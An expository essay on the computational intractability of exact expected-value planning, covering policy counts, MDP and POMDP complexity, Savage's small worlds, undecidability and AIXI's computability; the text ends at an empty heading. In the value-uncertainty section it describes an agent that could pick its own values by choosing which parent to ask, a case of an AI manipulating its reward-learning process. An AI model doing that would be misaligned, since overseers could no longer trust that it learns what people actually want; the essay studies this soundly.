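# Why the policy with the highest expected value cannot be computed exactly, and what sampling and robustness bounds offer instead

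## The exact problem and how fast it grows

In decision theory, the standard rule for an agent (a person, an organisation or a computer program) facing uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is easy to calculate for a single choice with a few outcomes. But most choices that matter come in sequences, and an early action changes both the later options and what the agent knows when it faces them. The agent then has to compare policies, which are rules that assign an action to every history of actions and observations that might arise. Except in small problems, there are too many policies for any computer to check one by one. Often the agent is also unsure what is valuable, and has to average over competing accounts of value too.

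Much of the theory concerns whether there is a shortcut to finding the best policy without going through the whole list. For many problems there probably isn't one, and for some this has been proven. Practitioners therefore use substitutes. Some programs simulate a sample of possible futures and ignore the rest. Other methods drop the average and look for a policy that does tolerably well under the worst model the decision-maker considers plausible. We need to compare these substitutes with the exact problem to see what they give up.

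### Histories, policies and beliefs

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the basic objects. An agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, called the horizon. The record up to any point is called a history. For each history, the policy specifies the probability of each next action. For each history and action, the environment specifies the probability of each observation. Multiplying these probabilities along a complete history gives the probability of that history under the policy.

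A policy is deterministic if, after each history, it assigns all the probability to one action. An agent can also randomise, for instance by drawing one deterministic policy at random before it starts. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) calls this a mixed policy. Mixing does not raise the highest achievable expected value, because the value of a mixed policy is an average of the values of the deterministic policies in it and so cannot exceed the best of them.

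A sequence of choices can be treated as a single choice of policy, or plan. Savage (1972) defended this approach in *Foundations of Statistics* with the example of a cook making an omelet. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten, and can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Someone might object that a spoiled omelet would require further decisions about breakfast. Savage replied that "break into bowl" should then be split into several options, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if the omelet is spoiled.

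How hard it is to find the best plan depends heavily on what the agent can see. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the agent always knows the current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a reward and the probability of each next state. Because the current state and action determine these probabilities, the agent can ignore the past. The best policy is then a table with one action for each state and each number of steps left, which the agent can fill in backwards. With one step left, it picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. With two steps left, it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and the average value, already computed, of the states that action may lead to.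 It repeats this calculation up to the full horizon.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't see the state directly. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The agent receives observations that depend on the state and uses them to maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. To update the belief, it calculates how likely its last action was to lead to each state, given its previous belief. It then multiplies each result by the probability of the latest observation in that state and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

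Their small example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with probability one third on each ordinary square. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10 on the first square and 0.45 on each of the second and fourth. After another move east without seeing the goal, its belief on the fourth square rises to 0.736. Most of what the agent has learned comes from not seeing the goal. The belief holds everything in the history that helps to predict the state, so a policy can depend on the belief alone. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a finite table with one row per state is no longer enough.

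### The objective

Suppose the agent also has several value hypotheses, numbered 1, 2 and so on. Each is a candidate account of what is good, in the form of a function Uᵢ that assigns a number to every complete history h, and each has a probability P(i). The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σᵢ Σₕ P(i) · P(h | π, i) · Uᵢ(h)

and the exact problem is to find the policy for which V(π) is largest. The double sum runs over every value hypothesis and every possible future, and each term is a probability times a value. The middle factor, the probability of a future under the policy if hypothesis i is true, leaves room for observations that bear on the hypotheses, such as a person's answer to a question about what they want. Uncertainty about how the world works needs no separate symbol, because the agent can average over models of the environment when it computes that factor.

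Daniel Dewey proposed roughly this kind of agent in 2011, in "Learning What to Value". According to the LessWrong article *value learning*, his agent considers all possible utility functions and weights them by their Bayesian probabilities. The formula assumes that the hypotheses share a scale, so that a gain of 10 under one can offset a loss of 10 under another. That assumption is disputable, but the sum is meaningless without it.

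### Counting the policies

A deterministic policy is easiest to count as a tree. The top node holds the first action. One branch leaves it for each possible observation, and at the end of each branch sits the action to take next. With m observations and horizon T, the tree has 1 + m + m² + … + m^(T−1) nodes, which adds up to (m^T − 1)/(m − 1). Each node is a decision point at which the agent may place any of its k actions, so the number of different policies is k to the power of the number of decision points:

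k^((m^T − 1)/(m − 1))

*Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) derives this formula and notes that a tree with two observations and three levels has seven nodes. With two possible actions at each node, there are 2⁷, or 128, policies.

| Horizon | Decision points | Deterministic policies (two actions, two observations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
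| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

To build a tree with one more level, the agent chooses a first action and attaches one of the existing trees to each possible observation. With two actions and two observations, the fewest that leave the agent anything to choose and anything to learn, each extra step therefore squares the number of policies and doubles the result. A computer that evaluated a billion policies a second would need about two seconds to evaluate them all for horizon 5, some 290 years for horizon 6, and about 5 × 10²¹ years for horizon 7.

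The exact figures depend on what counts as a history. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) lets a policy depend on the agent's own past actions as well as its observations, which gives 21 decision points at horizon 3 and 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, policies. Most of the extra policies behave the same as others. An agent that follows a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its observations, so the larger policy tables contain entries for histories it will never reach. Under either definition, the number of policies grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the horizon appears in the exponent of an exponent.

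A problem can have very many possible policies and still be easy to solve. An MDP with four states, two actions and ten steps has a policy table with 40 entries, so there are 2⁴⁰ policies, over a trillion. That is too many to check by brute force, but the backward calculation finds the best one with 40 comparisons between two actions.

POMDPs also have a backward calculation, which Kaelbling and colleagues explain. The value of a fixed policy tree is the average of its values in the separate states, weighted by the belief. On a graph with the belief along the bottom, each tree is a straight line (or, with more states, a flat surface), and the best achievable value is the upper edge of all the lines. The agent discards any tree that never touches the upper edge and builds longer trees only from the rest. Kaelbling and colleagues note that it is rare for every tree to survive, so this pruning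 often saves a lot of computation. However, according to *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015), the number of straight pieces in the upper edge still grows doubly exponentially with time in the worst case, and exact computation is practical only when the sets of states, actions and observations are all small.

Even storing one policy becomes a problem as the horizon grows. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that in a POMDP each observable history might require a different action, and *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) says that a written-out policy takes space exponential in the horizon. With two observations and horizon 50, a complete policy has about 10¹⁵ entries. An agent given the best policy might still be unable to store it, unless the policy has a pattern that allows a shorter description.

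### When uncertainty about values adds work

Whether value hypotheses make the problem harder in proportion to their number depends on whether the agent can learn anything about them in time. In a small example, hypothesis 1 has probability 0.7 and hypothesis 2 has probability 0.3. Acting is worth +10 if hypothesis 1 is true and −20 if hypothesis 2 is true, and refraining is worth 0 either way. The agent can also first ask which hypothesis is true and get a correct answer, but asking subtracts 1 from the total value.

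| Policy | If hypothesis 1 is true | If hypothesis 2 is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first, then act only under hypothesis 1 | +9 | −1 | 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 6 |

Start without the option to ask. Nothing the agent observes then bears on the hypotheses, so the probability of a future no longer depends on i, and the sum can change its order:

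V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · [Σᵢ P(i) · Uᵢ(h)]

The expression in brackets is a single utility function, the average of all the candidates. In the example it assigns 1 to acting and 0 to refraining, and an agent certain of that function would choose exactly as the uncertain agent does. More hypotheses require more averaging, but the remaining planning problem is no larger with a thousand than with one. This also holds if the agent learns which hypothesis is true only after its last decision, because the information can no longer affect what it does.

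Once the agent can ask, the true hypothesis behaves like a hidden state that never changes, and the agent's belief has to cover every combination of a state of the world and a hypothesis about value. The answers also add branches to the tree. The number of policies rises from two to six, because an agent that asks can then act or refrain after each of two answers. The three asking policies missing from the table are poor, but a planner still needs a way to exclude them. Asking and then acting regardless of the answer is worth 0, asking and then refraining regardless is worth −1, and doing the opposite of what the answer recommends is worth −7.

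If asking carried no penalty, the agent would expect 7 from asking, against 1 from acting without asking, so it should accept any penalty up to 6. Kaelbling and colleagues say that gathering information is worthwhile only if the gain in value exceeds the penalty for getting it. The best choice also depends on p, the probability of hypothesis 1. Acting is worth 30p − 20, asking 10p − 1 and refraining 0. Plotted against p, these are three straight lines, and the highest is refraining up to p = 0.1, asking from 0.1 to 0.95, and acting above 0.95. An agent that acted on its most probable hypothesis would act without asking at p = 0.7, and would expect 1 instead of the 6 it could get by asking.

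Longer problems combine the two situations. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that acts for a while under uncertainty about the reward function and then learns the true one. Roughly, the best policy balances the agent's expected return before that moment against its expected return afterwards. Before it learns the true function, the agent has only the averaged function to guide it, but it also has reason to keep its options open because it will later be pursuing a function it does not yet know.

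This assumes that the question uncovers a fact that already existed. Armstrong and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent recommends. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The mother will certainly recommend banking and the father medicine. If the child treats the answer as settling what is valuable, it can pick its own values by choosing which parent to ask, and a maximiser will ask the mother. The equivalent in the example above is a leading question that always gets the answer "hypothesis 1". An agent that scored itself by that answer would be certain of scoring 9. Under the formula, however, an answer that is the same in every case is no evidence, so the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3, and the policy of asking the question and then acting is worth 0. The exact problem only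 makes sense for learning processes that Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable, meaning that the values they arrive at depend on the environment and lie outside the agent's control. They liken such a process to ordinary Bayesian updating.

### The classes of hard problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. To fit planning into this scheme, they usually turn it into the yes-or-no question of whether some policy has an expected value of at least v. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is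 the class of problems that ask how many such proofs there are, and adding up the probabilities of many possible futures is a closely related task. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. EXPTIME contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. NEXP is like NP, except that checking the proof may take exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs.

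P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME and NEXP form a chain in which each class contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, but not that it is smaller than NP or even PSPACE, although nearly everyone in the field believes both. So a planning problem proved to be among the hardest in EXPTIME has no fast method, but for one among the hardest in PSPACE, that conclusion depends on the unproven belief that P is smaller than PSPACE.

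The natural way to prove that a good policy exists is to produce one. In an MDP, the policy is a table of modest size. In a POMDP, a written-out policy can be exponentially long, so guessing a policy and checking it shows only that the problem is in NEXP. Sharper arguments give tighter upper bounds for some versions, and hardness theorems establish which complexity class each version belongs to. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined, is an extreme case. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes AIXI as treating every computer program as a possible model of the world, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length, and maximising expected value over all of them. AIXI is fully defined, and Hutter proved that it maximises expected value, but no machine can compute it.

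### Savage's small worlds

Savage recognized the difficulty before most of this vocabulary existed. He called the idea of choosing a complete policy in advance the "Look before you leap" principle. Taken to its extreme, it would require a person to consider every conceivable policy for the rest of their life, in the smallest detail, and choose one now. "This is utterly ridiculous," he wrote, because the task is nothing like what a human being can do, not because the person might later regret the plan. He thought people couldn't plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. Chess programs have since surpassed every human player, but they did it without comparing complete policies for the game.

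The opposing proverb is that one can cross that bridge when one comes to it. In Savage's view, people who cross their bridges one at a time are confining their attention to a world small enough to let them look before they leap within it. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians have forgotten this limit and treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. *Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if there are bridges one cannot cross in advance. Binmore's reading is slightly stronger than Savage's text. Savage ridicules the grand plan, but in the same passage he argues that looking before leaping is still the right principle to study, because every manageable decision applies it on a smaller scale.

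The reduction leaves out uncertainty about what each consequence is worth. In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the cash depends on whether someone in his family falls ill, even though the small world includes all three options as certain outcomes. In Savage's terms, a consequence in the small world is an act in the grand world, with uncertain results of its own, and a state of the small world is a set of grand-world states.

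Shrinking the problem in this way can distort the probabilities. Suppose that Jones gives inflation a probability of 0.25, and that owning a car rather than the cash is worth 3 units to him if there is inflation and 1 unit if there is not. He is offered a bet on inflation, with the car as the prize and the cash as the consolation. The car averages 1.5 units more than the cash, and half of that comes from the inflation case (0.25 × 3 = 0.75), so his bets will look like those of someone who gives inflation a probability of 0.5. A small world can therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms of consistent choice and still have the wrong probabilities. Savage called such a world a pseudo-microcosm. A small world is sound only if the difference in value between any two prizes is the same whichever small-world event occurs. That seems safe for a lottery, where nobody's need for a car depends on the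 number drawn. In general, Savage admitted, he saw no way to verify the condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought the risk of being misled was remote, but he had no general rule for choosing a small world and left the choice to judgment and experience.

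## Proofs that exact optimisation is infeasible

Savage thought it absurd to plan a whole life in advance, but he did not prove that no clever method could do it. Complexity theorists have proved results of this kind, mostly by reduction, a quick mechanical translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If every problem in a class translates into planning, then planning is "hard" for that class, because a fast planner would solve everything in it quickly. If planning also belongs to the class, it is "complete" for that class. Planning problems range from one that computers solve routinely to one that no algorithm can solve.

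### Fully observed problems

The easiest case is an MDP whose description lists every state. The backward calculation solves it in polynomial time for a finite horizon, and linear programming does so for an infinite one. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is P-complete, which means that parallel processors most likely can't speed it up dramatically. The difficulty comes from chance, since parallel methods are very fast when every action has only one possible result.

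Most realistic problems have too many states to list, so planners describe a state by a set of yes-or-no facts and give rules for how each action changes them. Fifty such facts define about 10¹⁵ states. The backward calculation takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number is exponential in the length of the description. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) reports that, for problems described this way, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, or PSPACE-complete if the plan may take only a polynomial number of actions.

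P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time method exists for the general problem. The same is true of some problems that were not constructed to be hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1994) proves that finding the best way to route and order jobs in a network of queues is EXPTIME-complete.

### Evaluating one plan and searching for the best

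Maximising the objective V(π) involves computing the expected value of a given policy and finding the policy with the highest expected value. Either task can be hard when the other is easy.

In Littman and colleagues' example of building a sand castle, the two facts are whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. With time for two actions, digging and then building succeeds with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8, and building twice succeeds with probability ¼ + ¾ × ¼ = 7/16, so it is better to skip the moat. Each calculation adds up the probabilities of the futures that end with a castle, and the number of those futures grows exponentially with more facts and actions.

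There is probably no general shortcut for this sum. Suppose each of the n yes-or-no variables in a logical formula is set by tossing a fair coin. The probability that the formula comes out true is the number of assignments that make it true, divided by 2ⁿ. Anyone who could always compute this probability exactly could count those assignments, which is a #P-complete problem. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in belief networks, which are diagrams of variables with a table of probabilities for each one. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that it is #P-complete. Littman and colleagues found the same difficulty in planning, even without a search over plans. Evaluating a single fixed sequence of actions in a compactly described problem is complete for PP, the yes-or-no counterpart of #P.

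Search alone can also make the problem hard. Suppose the description lists every state but the agent observes nothing. A plan is then a sequence of actions, and a computer can evaluate one quickly by updating the belief after each action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that finding the best sequence is still NP-complete.

In a compactly described problem, the difficulty of finding a good plan combines with the difficulty of evaluating it. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a good enough fixed sequence of actions exists is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems a computer could solve by guessing an answer and then checking it with a PP calculation. They limited the question to plans short enough to write down.

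### From a logical formula to a POMDP

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved in 1987 that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the agent receives partial observations. The proof starts from the standard PSPACE-complete problem, which is deciding whether quantified formulas are true. For example, "for every y there is a z such that (y or z) and (not-y or not-z)" is true because z can always be the opposite of y. If the order is swapped, so that a single z has to work for every y, the statement is false.

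The reduction turns the formula into a POMDP:

1. The process picks one of the bracketed parts, called clauses, at random and does not tell the agent which.
2. It goes through the variables in order. For a "for every" variable, it tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. For a "there is" variable, the agent chooses the value.
3. The hidden state records only the clause, the current position in the list, and whether any value so far has made the clause true.
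4. After the last variable, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is not.

With m clauses and n variables, the translation needs about 2mn states, so it is quick. If the formula is true, the agent can make every clause true whatever the coins show, and its expected reward is exactly 1. If the formula is false, every policy leaves some clause false for some run of coin tosses. There is a positive probability that this run occurs and that clause is picked, so the expected reward is below 1. A method for deciding whether some policy has an expected reward of at least 1 would therefore decide whether the formula is true.

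In the swapped example, the agent has to set z before the coin decides y. With probability 1/2, y and z match, which makes one of the two clauses false. The process has picked that clause with probability 1/2, so the best policy is worth 3/4. If the agent could see which clause was picked, it would set z to satisfy it and always receive 1. The problem is hard because a single course of action has to work for all the clauses that the agent can't rule out.

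A false formula with 100 clauses and 50 coin tosses may lower the best value by less than 10⁻¹⁷, so this reduction does not show whether a nearly optimal policy is easier to find than an optimal one.

To complete the proof, we need an algorithm that uses only polynomial memory. With one agent, the best continuation after any history depends only on the belief. The algorithm can therefore evaluate the tree of histories one branch at a time, keeping each branch's value and erasing the working. This may take exponential time, but the memory used stays polynomial if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the description.

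Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that computing a policy in advance probably doesn't avoid the problem either. Even with unlimited computation beforehand, an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory while acting.

### Two agents with separate observations

The branch-by-branch method fails when two agents share a goal but each has its own observations. One agent's best action then depends on what the other does after every history that the first agent can't rule out, so an algorithm can't solve each branch separately and then erase it. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NEXP-complete, even if the two agents' observations together reveal the state.

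The proof starts from a tiling puzzle. The input gives the side length of a square board, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may sit next to each other. The question is whether tiles can fill the board without breaking the rules. A side length of about a million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the board has about 10¹² squares.

In the planning problem, the process draws two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent has to name a tile for its own square without knowing the other's. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must obey the puzzle's rules. To avoid every possible penalty, the agents must answer from one valid tiling of the whole board that they agreed on in advance, so a penalty-free joint policy contains a solution to the puzzle.

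Bernstein and colleagues had to keep the process small, because a state for every pair of squares would make the translation exponentially long. Their process therefore stores only one digit of each location it generates. Later it makes the agents repeat their locations digit by digit, and uses those digits to work out whether the squares are equal or adjacent. To deter false answers, it penalises an agent that repeats the stored digit wrongly, and the agents don't know which digit that is.

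### A human who knows the goal

This result does not apply to one important two-agent problem, the assistance game. In this game, a human and an assistant work towards the human's goal, but only the human knows it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version in 2016 called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. The only private information is the goal, which never changes and is one of a known list of value hypotheses.

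The game can be reduced to a POMDP in which the hidden state is the goal and the single decision-maker is a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a table with one action for each possible goal. The human takes the action listed for the true goal. The coordinator sees this action and updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule. Any pair of policies for the two players is also a policy for the coordinator, so the reduction excludes none of these pairs.

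Suppose the human can either reach for a cup or wait, and wants either tea or coffee. The table "reach if tea, wait if coffee" reveals the goal in one step, while "reach in either case" reveals nothing. There are four such tables. In general, k human actions and g possible goals give kᵍ tables, which is 59,049 for three actions and ten goals. Each step therefore requires a lot of computation, but an algorithm can try the tables one after another in the same memory, so the problem stays within PSPACE for a horizon of polynomial length.

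Avoiding NEXP-hardness depends on the assumption about what the players see. If each player also has private observations of the world, the game is NEXP-hard, because it includes the problem of Bernstein and colleagues as the special case with only one possible goal.

### No algorithm for the infinite horizon

With no limit on the number of steps, even a single agent faces an undecidable problem. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* by adapting a result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of symbols, changing state at random with probabilities that depend on the symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in one of a designated set of states. The result is that the emptiness problem, which asks whether any string is accepted with probability above a given threshold, is undecidable.

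In the planning version, each symbol becomes an action, the agent observes nothing, and a further action, "stop", ends the process and gives a reward of 1 in an accepting state. A policy is then a string followed by "stop", and its expected value is the string's probability of acceptance.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs that no algorithm solves the emptiness problem. The earliest, by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969, relies on Post's correspondence problem. Given a set of dominoes, each with one word on the top and another on the bottom, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of them, with repeats allowed, spells the same word along both rows. No algorithm can do this in every case, even when the set has only five dominoes. In the original emptiness problem, the policy has to exceed a threshold. A simplified version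 of the proof only requires the policy to reach the threshold, but Rote notes that the problem is undecidable either way.

1. A memory cell starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability. To add a digit to a word, the process leaves the cell alone with probability 1/2 and otherwise overwrites it with the digit. The probability that the cell holds 1 is then a binary fraction that records the whole word, latest digit first. Adding 1 gives 3/4, and then adding 0 gives 3/8. Different words always give different fractions.
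2. The process keeps one cell for the top row and another for the bottom row. Each action adds a domino to both. Call the two fractions p and q.
3. When the agent stops, the process runs two independent tests on separate copies of the cells. One test passes with probability (1 + p − q)/2 and the other with probability (1 + q − p)/2. The process can arrange this by tossing a coin to decide which row to inspect.
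4. The agent receives 1 if both tests pass. This has probability (1 − (p − q)²)/4, which equals 1/4 if p = q and is smaller otherwise.

Take two dominoes, one with 1 above 10 and one with 00 above 0. If the agent plays only the first, p is 3/4, q is 3/8, and the expected reward is about 0.215. If it plays the first and then the second, both rows read 100, p and q are both 3/16, and the expected reward is exactly 0.25. So if the agent has to play at least one domino, a policy worth at least 1/4 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm for the planning question would therefore solve Post's problem, which no algorithm can do. By trying longer and longer sequences, a computer will eventually find a solution if one exists, but if none exists, it may never be able to establish that.

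The planning problem has few states and simple rules. The agent's finite memory cells can encode a word of unlimited length only because probabilities can be arbitrarily fine. However, undecidability also extends to some approximate versions of the question. Another proof, which Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched in 1989, produces automata for which either some string is accepted with probability close to 1 or every string is accepted with probability close to 0. The difficulty therefore does not lie entirely in distinguishing values as close as 0.25 and 0.2499999.

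The problem is undecidable even for small models. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs a single automaton with seven states and five symbols for which this holds. Only the starting probabilities vary between instances. In planning terms, the agent knows the model completely and has five actions besides stopping, yet no algorithm can answer the question for every initial belief.

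Madani and colleagues extended their result to discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. With discounting, an algorithm can compute the best value to within any chosen margin, because it can ignore the distant future. It can therefore determine whether the best value is above or below the threshold, unless the two are exactly equal, which no finite precision can confirm.

### Proofs and conjectures

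Some of these results hold outright, and others depend on an unproved conjecture.

| Problem | Complexity | What rules out a polynomial-time method |
|---|---|---|
| MDP, states listed | P-complete | Nothing; such methods exist |
| POMDP without observations, finite horizon | NP-complete | Conjecture that P ≠ NP |
| Value of one action sequence, compact MDP | PP-complete | Conjecture that P ≠ PP |
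| POMDP, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | Conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE |
| Best policy, compact MDP | EXPTIME-complete | Proof |
| Two agents with separate observations, finite horizon | NEXP-complete | Proof |
| POMDP, infinite horizon | Undecidable | Proof |

NP lies inside PP, and PP lies inside PSPACE, so a proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ PP and P ≠ PSPACE. But finite-horizon POMDPs could remain intractable even if every problem in NP had a fast solution method.

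For two agents, Bernstein and colleagues can rule out a polynomial-time algorithm because P is provably smaller than NEXP. Their stronger claim, that the problem takes more than exponential time in the worst case, depends on the unproven belief that EXPTIME is smaller than NEXP.

In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) describe the optimal policy as provably not computable in polynomial time when the agent lacks full information or the description is very compact. This is consistent with the conjecture in the table's row for POMDPs, because the table concerns a yes-or-no question. Writing out a whole policy with exponentially many entries takes exponential time, and proving this requires no conjecture.

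### Hard problems and easy instances

All of these theorems concern infinite families of problems. For a problem provably outside P, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some members of the family. Such an algorithm might still succeed on most members, or on all the ones anyone cares about. For example, a person can solve the tea-and-coffee game in their head, even though it belongs to a family with very hard members.

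Undecidability doesn't apply to single cases. For any particular POMDP and threshold, the correct answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial programs prints it. The theorem rules out a general method for telling which program is right. Showing that a particular planning problem is hard in practice requires other evidence, such as the failure of good algorithms on it.

Practical restrictions do not always remove the hard cases, so each one needs checking. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) studied a very simple kind of policy, in which the agent observes nothing, remembers nothing, and draws its action from the same probability distribution at every step. Finding the best distribution is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if the agent must always take the same action, because a computer can test each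 action in turn.

The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two joined by a line. In the corresponding MDP, each action picks a point, and the agent receives a penalty whenever two successive picks are the same point or joined points. The best lottery spreads its probability evenly over the largest set of unconnected points, because it is then penalised only for repeats. The size of the set can be calculated from this lottery's penalty.

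Vlassis and colleagues also found a tractable case. If every action is as likely to move the process from state A to state B as from B to A, and the rewards are proportional to the starting probabilities, some single action does at least as well as any random mix of actions. A computer can then find the best policy by testing the actions one by one. This result and the hardness result concern equally simple policies, so the simplicity of a policy doesn't determine how hard it is to find.

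### How far AIXI is from computable

The agents discussed so far know the model of their environment. AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, instead averages over every computable environment. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how far AIXI is from being computable.

The proof that AIXI is not computable works by contradiction. Suppose that some program computes AIXI's actions. Then an adversarial environment can run a copy of that program and compare its output with the agent's actions. The reward is 0 as long as the two match, and 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive prior weight w. AIXI always matches the copy, so it receives no reward in this environment, and its estimate of its own future reward falls towards 0. But the environment has predicted every observation correctly, so its weight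 has not fallen, and deviating must be worth at least w. Eventually the estimate drops below w, and AIXI should deviate because it maximises expected reward. It never does, so no program can compute its actions.

A program can sometimes approach a quantity that it cannot compute. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Whether a program ever halts is limit computable, because one can guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer can approach it and it can't guide practical research. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses the same standard.

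One reason AIXI in its original infinite-horizon form can fail this test is that two actions may be tied in value. A computer can approximate the two values ever more closely without ever determining whether they are exactly equal. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

The other reason is that some of the programs in AIXI's average stop producing output, which means their worlds end, and the original definition counts only the rewards in futures that continue forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and then the world continues forever with no further reward. An agent that follows the original definition chooses the tiny reward. If the definition is changed to count rewards received before the world ends, the agent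 chooses the reward of 1, and an ε-optimal version of it becomes limit computable.

For some choices of the programming language that sets the prior weights, even ε-optimal behaviour is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem. Most of the difficulty comes from averaging over all programs. Leike and Hutter show that an ε-optimal policy is computable in the ordinary sense if the agent knows the environment, the environment is computable and never ends, and the discounting is computable. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI rests, is also incomputable, even though it involves no choice of actions. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places its variants at different levels of the arithmetical hierarchy.

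### When the expected value does not exist

Leike and Hutter assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the discount weights have a finite sum. Without limits like these, a policy may have no finite expected value to compute. For example, if hypothesis n has probability 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the outcome under it is worth 2ⁿ, then every term of the expected value is 1 and the sum is infinite.

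De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* that an agent like AIXI can't avoid this by using a computable rule to choose probabilities that fall faster than the values rise. He assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a computable function bounds this probability from below. He also assumes that utility is unbounded above, and that for any number, a program can find a finite run of observations that guarantees at least that much utility.

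Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. B is not computable, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has observed so far and then delivers at least as much utility as the number printed. The environment is only slightly more complicated to describe than the program, so if the program is the nth, the environment's probability is at least 1/f(n) for some computable function f. The utility exceeds f(n) for infinitely many of these environments, so the sum for the expected value contains infinitely many terms of at least 1, whichever policy the agent follows.

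The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined. More evidence doesn't help, because the environments that cause the problem match all the observations to date. More computing power doesn't help either, because the comparison the agent must make between policies has no answer.

De Blanc questions his own assumption that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about their perception of their family and not about the family. The theorem also does not cover utility with fixed upper and lower limits. In that case the sum always converges and the exact problem is again well defined, though no easier to solve.

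## Proofs about near-optimal policies

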